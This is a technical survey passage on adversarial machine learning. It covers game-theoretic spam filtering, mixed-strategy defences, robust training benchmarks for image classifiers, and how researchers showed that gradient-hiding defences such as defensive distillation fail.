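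Brückner and Scheffer compared the approaches on four email archives, training each filter on 400 early emails and testing it on later ones. Their best Stackelberg filter did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. It won 48 and lost 9 against a filter designed for purely malicious spammers. It won 16 and lost 14 against a filter based on a Nash equilibrium, so the assumed order of moves made little difference in this test. This is unsurprising because the spammers in the archives had never seen any of these filters and could not respond to them. On an archive that covered only a few months, the game-theoretic filters had little advantage.

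### A random choice between two filters

Suppose an email provider has one filter that examines wording and another that examines links. Running both on every email would block too much legitimate mail, so each email goes through only one. Spammers can disguise either the wording or the links, and these are their chances of getting an email through:

| | Disguised wording | Disguised links |
| --- | --- | --- |
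| Wording filter | 90% | 20% |
| Link filter | 20% | 90% |

If the provider always uses the wording filter, spammers who know this disguise the wording and succeed 90% of the time. Always using the link filter is no better, since they would disguise the links. No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium, because one side would always do better by switching.

A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities. If the provider uses the wording filter with probability q, disguised wording succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q), and disguised links succeed with probability 0.2q + 0.9(1 − q). At q = 0.5, both equal 0.55. At any other q, one disguise succeeds more often than that, and spammers would use it. The provider therefore does best by choosing between the filters with equal probability, which cuts the success rate from 90% to 55% without improving either filter. In equilibrium,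 the spammers also choose their disguise at random.

The provider has to make a new random choice of filter for every email. If it secretly chooses one filter and keeps it, the first disguised email still has a 55% chance of success. But if disguised wording fails, the link filter is probably running, and spammers who switch to disguised links have an 82% chance of success. A single secret choice is obfuscation, and the attacker learns the secret by testing. With a new choice each time, past results don't reveal which filter will examine the next email.

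Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, prove a general version of this result. They give a small example in which an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input, while an even random choice between them is wrong only three-quarters of the time. Their main theorem applies to any data distribution, given a bounded loss and some technical conditions. It states that

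min over mixtures of max over attacks = max over attacks of min over mixtures

Both sides give the defender's average loss. On the left, the defender commits to a mixture of classifiers and the attacker replies. On the right, the attacker commits first. Since the two are equal, moving first costs the defender nothing, even if the attacker knows the classifiers and their probabilities. The attacker must not know which classifier will come up next. (Strictly, the defender may only be able to get as close to the minimum as desired, so the theorem guarantees approximate equilibria.)

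Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, studied attackers who incur a small penalty for each change. They prove that no equilibrium exists if both sides make fixed choices, and that for every fixed classifier, some mixture of classifiers, with one drawn at random, does better in the worst case. In their experiment on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for ordinary adversarial training. These figures are only upper bounds, because attacks stronger than those of 2020 could lower them. Pinot and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks had defeated earlier defences in which several classifiers vote, though their own method draws one classifier at random instead.

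The benefit of the random choice also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. It cuts a bulk spammer's deliveries by almost two-fifths. But if tries are independent, an attacker who needs to get only one email through has a 91% chance of succeeding within three tries, about the same as the chance of succeeding in one try against a known filter.

### Retraining in turns

A provider that always switches to whichever filter works best against the latest spam never reaches the even mixture. It runs the wording filter until spammers disguise their wording, switches to the link filter, and switches back when they disguise their links. The success rate alternates between 90% and 20% as long as both sides keep responding to each other.

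Dalvi and colleagues saw a similar cycle when they repeated their game for several rounds. The spammers added innocent words, and the next filter learned to treat those words as suspicious. The spammers then stopped using them, so the filter after that classified them as innocent, and the spammers added them again. The filter's performance alternated between two values, though the corrected filter did better than the ordinary one in every round.

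Adversarial training also proceeds in turns, though in much smaller steps. Mądry and colleagues saw the worst-case loss fall steadily. But if the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, no single model would lead both sides to stop changing.

### When defending pays

Robust training usually costs some ordinary accuracy, so it can do more harm than good if attacks are rare. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, calculate the share of correct answers when attackers alter a share s of the inputs:

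(1 − s) × ordinary accuracy + s × robust accuracy

Suppose an ordinary model correctly classifies 95% of unaltered inputs and 5% of attacked ones, while a robustly trained model correctly classifies 87% and 45%. Robust training then lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points on unaltered inputs and raises it by 40 on attacked ones. It therefore improves overall accuracy only if s, the share of inputs that are attacked, is more than 8/(8 + 40), or about 17%. Samsinger and colleagues also get a break-even point of about 17% from the published results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

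This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is often wrong. If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the break-even share in the example falls to 2%. Attackers may never target even 2% of a photo-sorting program's inputs, but they may target a far larger share of a fraud detector's.

The attacker also has to decide whether an attack is worth making. In the model of Samsinger and colleagues, attacking pays if the success rate is above

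(cost of an attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

If an attempt costs $1, success earns $100 and failure has no penalty, attacking is profitable on average when the chance of success is above a threshold of 1%. Cutting the success rate from 95% to 55% would not deter this attacker. Samsinger and colleagues think real thresholds are usually near zero because few such attackers are punished. They therefore conclude that a rational attacker will attack whenever there is a slight chance of success.

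A penalty can change the outcome. If failure costs the attacker $300 and an attempt costs almost nothing, the threshold is 75%, and the robust model deters attacks completely. But once the attacks stop, the developer would prefer the more accurate ordinary model, and using it would bring the attackers back. In equilibrium, the developer uses each model half the time, and attackers alter one input in six, provided they control that many. The defence keeps attacks down to this level even though half of them are made against the ordinary model.

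### Searching and replaying after release

In a Stackelberg game, the attacker replies once to the developer's move. The core of the argument against fixed models is that, after a release, the attacker can try one reply after another and reuse whichever works, while the developer cannot change the original move.

Goodfellow calculates what this means for a classifier that gets 2% of ordinary photographs wrong. An attacker who submits photographs one after another finds a mistake after 50 tries on average, and then submits that photograph over and over. Out of 10,000 submissions, about 99.5% produce errors. In general, if the ordinary error rate is r and the attacker makes m submissions, the error rate under attack is

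(m − 1/r) / m

Keeping this below 5% over 10,000 submissions would require an ordinary error rate of about 0.01%, which is probably unattainable for many tasks. Adversarial training makes matters slightly worse. It lowered the ordinary accuracy of one of Mądry and colleagues' models from 95.2% to 87.3%, which would shorten the average search from about 21 photographs to about 8.

The calculation is hard to dispute if the attacker can use any mistake the model makes, as a propagandist with many fake pictures may be able to. An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer out of many must search longer. Goodfellow says that in speech recognition, where an answer is a whole sentence, this simple attack is not very effective even against an undefended model.

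Replay also lets an attacker spread the cost of one search over many uses. Suppose a working attack costs $10,000 to find and earns $5 per use, so the attacker breaks even after 2,000 uses. If robust training makes the search ten times as expensive, breaking even takes 20,000 uses. A developer who blocks each attack after 5,000 uses would leave the attacker with a profit in the first case and a loss in the second. In this example, the attacker could still profit if the developer relied on only the training or only the blocking.

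### Models that change during use

Goodfellow calls any fixed model a "sitting duck" and argues that models will have to keep changing after release. He doesn't think adding randomness with fixed probabilities is enough, because the attacker can look for an input that the model gets wrong more than half the time and keep sending it. In the same way, the spammers in the two-filter game can keep sending the same disguise and get 55% of their emails through.

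Goodfellow's example of a changing defence is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to answer repeats. Each mistake then works only once, and the error rate under attack falls from nearly 100% to at most the ordinary error rate. He doesn't propose this for real use. Many people may legitimately submit the same email to a spam filter, and an attacker can make small changes to each copy. An attacker with a copy of the model can also collect 10,000 different mistakes in private and use each of them once, for an error rate of 100%.

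The memory stops exact repetition but corrects none of the model's mistakes. The two-filter game shows how much the provider can gain by switching filters without fixing their weaknesses. Suppose spammers take ten days to invent a new disguise and the provider takes two days to notice and switch filters. Their success rate is then 20% for ten days and 90% for two, an average of 32%. But once the spammers have both disguises ready, they need only a few test emails to find out which filter is running. If that takes an hour, their average rises to 89%, close to the 90% they would get if the provider never switched.

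Changing a model therefore helps if it forces the attacker to make a new search, and it helps more if that search takes a lot of work. Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether the knowledge that defeats a filter today would still be useful after retraining. That depends on how much the old and new models' weaknesses overlap. A useful model can also change only so much, because it has to keep giving correct answers to ordinary inputs. Goodfellow acknowledges that a changing model would have to behave almost predictably near the true boundary between classes, and suggests that it should decline to answer there.

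Reducing a model's weaknesses can help more than changing the model. If the provider could train one filter that let through only 50% of attacks using either disguise, that filter would do better than a random choice between the old filters, even if it were fixed and fully public. Goodfellow doubts that changing the model will be enough on its own. He expects a successful defence to combine several measures, including refusing to answer, having humans label suspicious inputs and limiting the number of queries. He also hopes for models that update so unpredictably that an attacker with a full copy soon loses the advantage, but he has no design for one.

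### Attackers with unknown aims

All these calculations need numbers for what attackers want and what they pay, and defenders rarely have them. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate how costly it was for spammers to change their emails, using the most recent emails in the training period. The estimate hardly affected performance on those emails, so the data could not show which value was right, although it mattered for later emails. A wrong guess about whether anyone will attack also has a price. On one email provider's archive, a Nash filter scored 0.925 against a simulated spammer who played the equilibrium, and an ordinary filter 0.912. With no attack, the Nash filter scored 0.924 and the ordinary one 0.957. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked emails that really were spam.)

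Dalvi and colleagues reply that each side can usually make a rough guess at the other's costs, though they expect that people will always have to step in when attackers do something unforeseen. Another reply, called adversarial risk analysis, is to put probabilities on the attacker's possible aims instead of assuming one set. *Adversarial classification* (2018), whose title is almost the same as that of Dalvi and colleagues' paper, applies this approach to the problem they posed.

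A worst-case strategy doesn't require knowing the attacker's aims. In the two-filter game, an even random choice limits spammers to 55% whatever they want, because both disguises do equally well against it. A provider that knows more about the spammers can do better. If 90% of them disguise their links out of habit, always using the wording filter would concede only 27%, compared with 83% for the link filter. The provider would then be exposed if the spammers changed their habit.

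None of these replies accounts for an attacker's move that is missing from the table. If spammers learn to put the whole advert in a picture, and these pictures get past either filter 95% of the time, choosing between the filters at random also lets 95% of them through.

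## Experiments on robustly trained image classifiers

Researchers have studied robust training most thoroughly on image classifiers, where the threat model is easy to state. The attacker has white-box access, may change each pixel by up to a small fixed amount, and succeeds if the model gives a wrong label. Since 2020 most researchers have tested their models with the same attacks, so results from different groups are comparable.

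### The standard test

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, whose 10,000 test photographs fall into ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The attack can usually change each colour value by at most 8/255 (8 on the scale from 0 to 255), as in Mądry and colleagues' training. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

AutoAttack, published by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in 2020, runs four attacks in turn. Two are versions of projected gradient descent with different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and the fourth uses only the model's answers. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail. The settings are fixed, so developers can't inflate their own defence's score by using weak attacks. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein retested more than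 50 defended models and got a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack scores.

An AutoAttack score is a success rate at a fixed budget. If a model's robust accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, AutoAttack fails on more images, but the score doesn't measure how much work the successful attacks took.

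### Robust accuracy since 2017

An ordinary network scores about 0% on the CIFAR-10 test, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44%. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) traces the later gains made without extra training images. TRADES reached 53.1%, altering the training images in more varied ways helped raise the best score to 60.1%, and a better network design brought it to 61.1%.

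Extra training images made a larger difference. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so researchers used image generators to produce millions more. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the same network trained on different mixtures of real and generated images. The attack used was a 40-step gradient attack, which is slightly weaker than AutoAttack. With real images only, the network classified 57% of attacked images correctly. With nine generated images for every real one, it classified 74% correctly, and its ordinary accuracy rose from 77% to 94%. Adding generated images can therefore improve both robustness and ordinary accuracy when the original training set is too small.

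The best AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 was 71.1% in 2023. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 73.7% with a larger network and 500 million training samples, most of them generated. Wu and colleagues reached 75.0% with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Making the network larger added about one point, as did training it longer, while a larger network trained five times as long gained almost four.

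In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed RobustBench data in July 2026, in which the highest score was 75.28%. That score belongs to a network with *MeanSparse* (2024), a component that developers add after robust training to block small variations around the average value of each internal feature. Such a component might also obstruct gradient attacks without removing the weakness, so this last small gain is less certain than the earlier ones. The newest models in Bunzel's data date from 2024, and the ranking is not entirely clear, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still puts Bartoldson and colleagues' model first.

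Small networks lag behind larger ones. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists scores of about 50% on CIFAR-10 for a small network trained with established methods from 2020 and 2023.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li et al., 2024) reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, beating the previous record by 11.4 points. It trained a network with a billion weights on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation needed, it used shrunken images and one-step attacks for most of the training, then full-size images and three-step attacks for a short final period.

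### Diminishing returns from computation

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 to find out how much robustness additional computation provides. The best robust accuracy at each level of computation roughly followed

robust accuracy = C × (computation)^0.01

where C is a constant. Ten times as much computation therefore multiplies robust accuracy by only about 1.02, which would turn 60% into 61.4%. It multiplies carbon emissions by about nine. The experiments covered only a hundredfold range of computation and used at most a million generated images, so they are a weak guide to much larger projects.

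Bartoldson and colleagues separated the effects of network size and training data. In its simplest form, their formula for the loss is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The researchers used the formula to find a better use of the same computation. The 2023 record holders had trained a network with 267 million weights to a robust accuracy of 70.7%. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same total computation, reached 71.6%.

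The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 advanced AI chips. This is hundreds of millions of times the computation that the paper's record model needed. The prediction assumes the same family of networks and the same training method, so a better method could change it.

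Part of the remaining 10% comes from a fault in the test, because an attack can change a small, blurry photograph so much that the original label no longer fits. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best model. With the help of GPT-4's answers, the team judged 727 of them invalid, either because they showed nothing clear or because they seemed to show something else. Leaving these out raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would also recognise all the images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole set, including the invalid images, would be about 90%. Three people from the same team are a small panel, but some of the altered images are plainly misleading, including one labelled "horse" that no longer looks like a horse to people either.

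These scaling studies measure the resources developers need to lower the success rate of a fixed attack, but not the resources an attacker needs to succeed.

### Lost ordinary accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report a model's accuracy on unaltered images, but not the accuracy it would have had with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench. The table gives two versions of the accuracy loss, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

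| Test | All robust models, compared with similar networks trained ordinarily | Ten most robust models, compared with the best ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 8.5 | 13.1 |

Neither comparison isolates the effect of robust training. The best ordinary models often have better designs or more data, which makes the loss in the last column look too large. The comparison with similar networks may make the loss look too small, since many robust models were trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary networks were not. For about half the models, Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network because nobody had published a figure for the same network.

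Even so, robust training on CIFAR-10 now sacrifices less accuracy on unattacked images. The most robust model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. If the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, the break-even share of attacked inputs under Samsinger and colleagues' formula is about 7%, compared with about 17% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

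### Changes the training did not cover

Experiments also show how much protection remains against changes outside the set allowed in training. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 defences against attacks under several kinds of limit. One limit restricts the change to each colour value, another the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and a third the total of all the changes. The table gives AutoAttack results for five of the CIFAR-10 models. The models differ in size and training data, so comparisons within a row are the most useful.

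| Limit used in training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 per colour value | At a straight-line distance of 0.5 | At a total change of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change per colour value | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Straight-line distance | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Total change | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| All three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| Number of pixels changed | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

The first model's drop to 9.1% is striking because a total change of 12 is fairly small. With colour values running from 0 to 1, changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 adds up to about 96. But the limit on the total still allows large changes to a few pixels, which were not part of the first model's training. Training against all three kinds of change gives more even protection, though the model in the table is weaker against each kind than the best specialist.

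An attacker can choose whichever kind of change works best. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading models. Talluri also describes an earlier benchmark, MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging combination. This result partly depends on how strong the strongest attacks were, since no classifier can withstand unlimited changes.

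Larger models may extend the protection to kinds of change they weren't trained against. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against changes limited per colour value. It also beat the previous records for models trained that way under two other limits, by about 14 points for a limit on straight-line distance and 13 points for a limit on the total change. Less precise kinds of change remain a problem. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that further training on attacks helped a standard network handle changes in structure but not changes in colour. Across many models, ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13%. The study's attacks included masks, image corruptions and changes of style, and a determined attacker could probably find worse ones.

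### How much work an attack takes

Scionis and colleagues also counted queries, so their results measure the effort of an attack better than a RobustBench score does. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the attacker's copy of the model. Under the limit on changes to each colour value, AutoAttack averaged about 190 queries per image on models with 0% robust accuracy, and about 6,700 on two models with 67.8% robust accuracy.

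Most of this 35-fold rise in queries comes from failed attacks. AutoAttack tries up to four attacks on each image and stops once one succeeds, so an image it can't break goes through all four. The averages for the 30 models closely fit a pattern of about 200 queries for each image that AutoAttack breaks and about 9,800 for each one it doesn't. By this estimate, the images that AutoAttack breaks on a robust model take about as many queries as those on a model with no robustness.

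On a model with 67.8% robust accuracy, an attacker who can use any photograph would therefore need to try about three, using perhaps 600 queries in total instead of 200. If the attacker needs a particular photograph misclassified, AutoAttack has about a two-in-three chance of failing.

More queries barely help the second attacker. Scionis and colleagues built attacks from minimum-norm methods, which look for the smallest change that fools the model instead of testing a single limit. They selected the best combination of methods on 17 of the models, checked it on the other 13, and then ran it with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Under the limit per colour value, going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any of the 30 models. For the images that survived, either no allowed change fools the model or the known gradient methods can't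 find one. Robust training has raised the number of queries needed to attack those images from a few hundred to more than 12,000, and may have made an attack within the limit impossible.

The new attacks also provide a check on AutoAttack. On the 13 models held back for checking, the new attacks and AutoAttack gave almost the same robust accuracy under the limit per colour value, though AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. Under the limit on straight-line distance, the new attacks lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. These differences are small compared with the gains since 2017. However, the new attacks all use gradients, so they would miss weaknesses that only another kind of attack could find.

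Minimum-norm attacks also measure how large a change the attacker has to make, and larger changes are easier for a person to notice. When Scionis and colleagues varied the straight-line distance, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. A buyer who expects stronger attacks than the standard test allows may therefore prefer a different model from the one at the top of RobustBench.

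### Robust models as a source of attacks

In *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025), Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa studied whether robust training makes attacks transfer more easily between models. They built 36 kinds of image network, each in an ordinary and a robust version. The main experiment used four small networks as sources of attacks and eight larger ones as targets, all in both versions. They altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs by up to 16/255 to fool each source, then gave them to the targets without further adjustment. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the altered photographs.

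| Source of the attack | Ordinary target | Robust target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust network | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust training helped the targets resist attacks from ordinary networks, but attacks from robust networks lowered the robust targets' accuracy the most, to 13.2%. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust training leads different networks to rely on similar features of an image, so a change that fools one is likely to fool another. Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on unaltered photographs, but that can't explain the drop, because the same targets were 48.1% accurate against attacks from ordinary networks.

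The limit of 16/255 is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and Awad and colleagues used a form of adversarial training that is faster and needs less compute than the one used for the record models. The results may therefore not apply to the best robust models under the standard limit. They are also success rates at a fixed budget. But these attacks need no queries to the target, and many robust models are free to download. A developer who publishes one may protect its own users against simple attacks while giving attackers a better tool against other developers' models.

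### The cost of training and the cost of attacking

According to Bartoldson and colleagues, attacking the training images in ten steps multiplies the computation in each round of training by about nine. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times for training as a whole.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis at Umeå University, Meyers (2025) compares this burden with the attacker's. Meyers found in large-scale experiments that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the task. Meyers concludes that attackers have a computational advantage over defenders.

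Bartoldson and colleagues' record model was trained with ten attack steps on each of 500 million training samples. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass, so the steps add up to 10 billion passes through the network. With the same amount of computation, an attacker who uses 200 passes per photograph could attack 50 million photographs.

This imbalance gives developers reason to question whether robust training is worth the cost, but it doesn't show that the training fails to make attacks more expensive. An attacker may spend far less than the developer and still spend much more than attacking an ordinary model would take. The developer also pays for the training once, while attackers pay for each new search. Meyers proposes reducing the developer's costs by using early measurements to reject vulnerable designs and by training on cheap, low-precision hardware, and reports that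 such hardware can improve robustness without lowering accuracy.

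## Experiments on defences that hide information from attackers

Hiding information from attackers usually takes a developer fewer resources than robust training. For example, the developer might make the gradient useless or disguise the weights file.

A defence of this kind can stop an attack algorithm without making the model any more robust. Suppose a model's score for the correct class is 1 − x, where x is one of its inputs, and the model gives a wrong answer when the score falls below 0.55. An attacker starts at x = 0.32. The gradient is −1, so the attacker raises x, and the answer changes just past 0.45. Suppose the developer then rounds x to the nearest tenth before it enters the model. The score is now 0.7 at both 0.32 and 0.33, so the gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves x unchanged. But 0.46 rounds to 0.5, which gives a score of 0.5 and a wrong answer,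 so an attacker can still find the same weakness by trying a few larger values of x.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked very strong for about eight months. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way to protect a network without generating attacks during training. A classifier calculates a raw score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

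probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T))

Here zᵢ is the raw score of class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. The developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for each training image, say 80% for "seven" and 20% for "one". The developer then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, sets T back to 1, and releases this second network.

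Papernot and colleagues reported that the attack success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on the MNIST digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They also reported that gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and took this to mean that the network had become less sensitive to small changes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a simpler explanation. During training, the network learns to make its raw scores about 100 times larger to compensate for the division by T. When the developer removes the division, the gaps between the scores become very large. If one class leads another by 500, the second gets a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. A computer using 32-bit numbers rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero.

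Carlini and Wagner divided the raw scores by 100 again before computing the gradient. With two other small changes, their attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of digits and changed 45 pixels on average.

A few days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also withstood the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, a much weaker test than a careful search. The following month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that three stronger attacks succeeded on every image, with or without distillation, in at most a few minutes each. Distillation did force attackers to make somewhat larger changes, raising the average straight-line change needed to reach a randomly chosen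 wrong class from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

The eight months measure how long it took for somebody to look closely at the defence. Nobody recorded how many hours that work took. Once Carlini and Wagner published the correction, anyone could apply it to any distilled network, so the delay ended for every attacker.

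### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradients that a defence's design makes useless to attackers, and describes three forms of them.

Shattered gradients occur when part of the defence has no useful slope, as in the rounding example. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000.

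Stochastic gradients come from random choices, such as resizing each picture by a random amount and adding a border of random width. The attacker computes the gradient for one random version, but the model may use a different one next time.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long calculations, because a calculation's overall slope is the product of the slopes of its steps. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.5 give an overall slope of about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred with a slope of 2 give about 10³⁰. The defence PixelDefend involves such a long calculation because it uses a generative model to repaint each picture pixel by pixel before classifying it.

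Attackers can get around shattered gradients by approximation. They run the real defence to get the model's answer, but substitute a smooth function for the step that shatters the gradient when they calculate it. In the rounding example, they treat the rounded x as if it were x, which restores the gradient of −1. The approximate gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction, because the search takes many steps and can correct its errors. Defences that clean up a picture are especially easy to approximate because they have to leave ordinary pictures almost unchanged, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the cleaning did nothing. Athalye and colleagues used this approach on PixelDefend too.

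To attack a random defence, an attacker can average gradients over many of its random versions. Suppose the true slope is 1 and each version adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then points the wrong way 42% of the time. Averaging 400 gradients reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.25, and the average points the wrong way only about once in 30,000 tries. In this example, the defence makes each step of the attack take 400 times as much computation but doesn't remove the weakness. Randomness gives more lasting protection if no single input fools most of the versions, as with the two spam filters, but here the versions shared the same weaknesses.

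### Nine defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks, which kept to the limits each developer had set, broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The table gives some of the results. The defences used different image collections, so the results can be usefully compared only within each row.

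| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Removing and restoring parts of the image | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Athalye and colleagues broke random resizing with an attack over many random versions of an image, which the defence's developers had dismissed as "computationally impossible". The attack reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials.

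The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. One, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Developers responded by testing their defences more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each chosen to illustrate a different idea, and published every result. Their attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Some of these defences did not hide gradients. One detector caught 71.4% of altered images in its developers' tests, but none once the attack gave them raw scores like those of an ordinary picture.

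One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, hides the gradient on purpose. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the input can alter which values survive, so the gradient at one point reveals little about the effect of a larger change. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16%. A similar network with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding the defence made the model much weaker. The program that generated attacks during training could not find the harmful inputs either, so the network never learned to withstand them. Thermometer encoding had the same effect, which is why it kept only 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone.

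The attack on k-Winners-Take-All also took a lot of computation. It averaged 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per image, whereas the developers' own attacks took 20 to 40 steps. Two million is an upper limit on what the attack needs, since Tramèr and colleagues did not look for the smallest number that would work. For such a small network, the calculation probably takes minutes on one graphics chip.

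Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. If so, hiding information at least means an attacker needs an expert. But the necessary techniques already existed, and AutoAttack, with fixed settings, lowered the scores of nearly all the defences that Croce and Hein retested. Neither team recorded how long its researchers worked, but both published their code, so later attackers did not have to repeat the work. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes defences as still being proposed and broken.

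### Signs that a defence only hides gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than attacks that take many small steps.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so it should always succeed.
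- Random guessing finds harmful changes where a gradient attack finds none.
- Allowing much larger changes does not raise the success rate.

The developers' own results for thermometer encoding showed the second sign. The adversarially trained version kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on images altered to fool a different model.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that researchers have started to treat a model as safe if it shows none of these signs. The signs do not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues are particularly concerned about defences that add random noise inside the network.

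### Disguised models on phones

A developer can also hide the model itself. Many phone apps contain a complete model so that they can run it quickly and without sending the user's data to a server. Anyone can unpack such an app, copy the model and attack the copy with white-box access.

*ModelObfuscator* (Zhou, Grundy and colleagues, 2023) uses five methods to disguise models stored in apps. It gives each layer a random name, moves the weights out of the model file into compiled code, records false sizes for the layers' outputs, and adds fake connections and fake layers. The developer ships the app with a modified library that ignores the false information and performs the original calculation.

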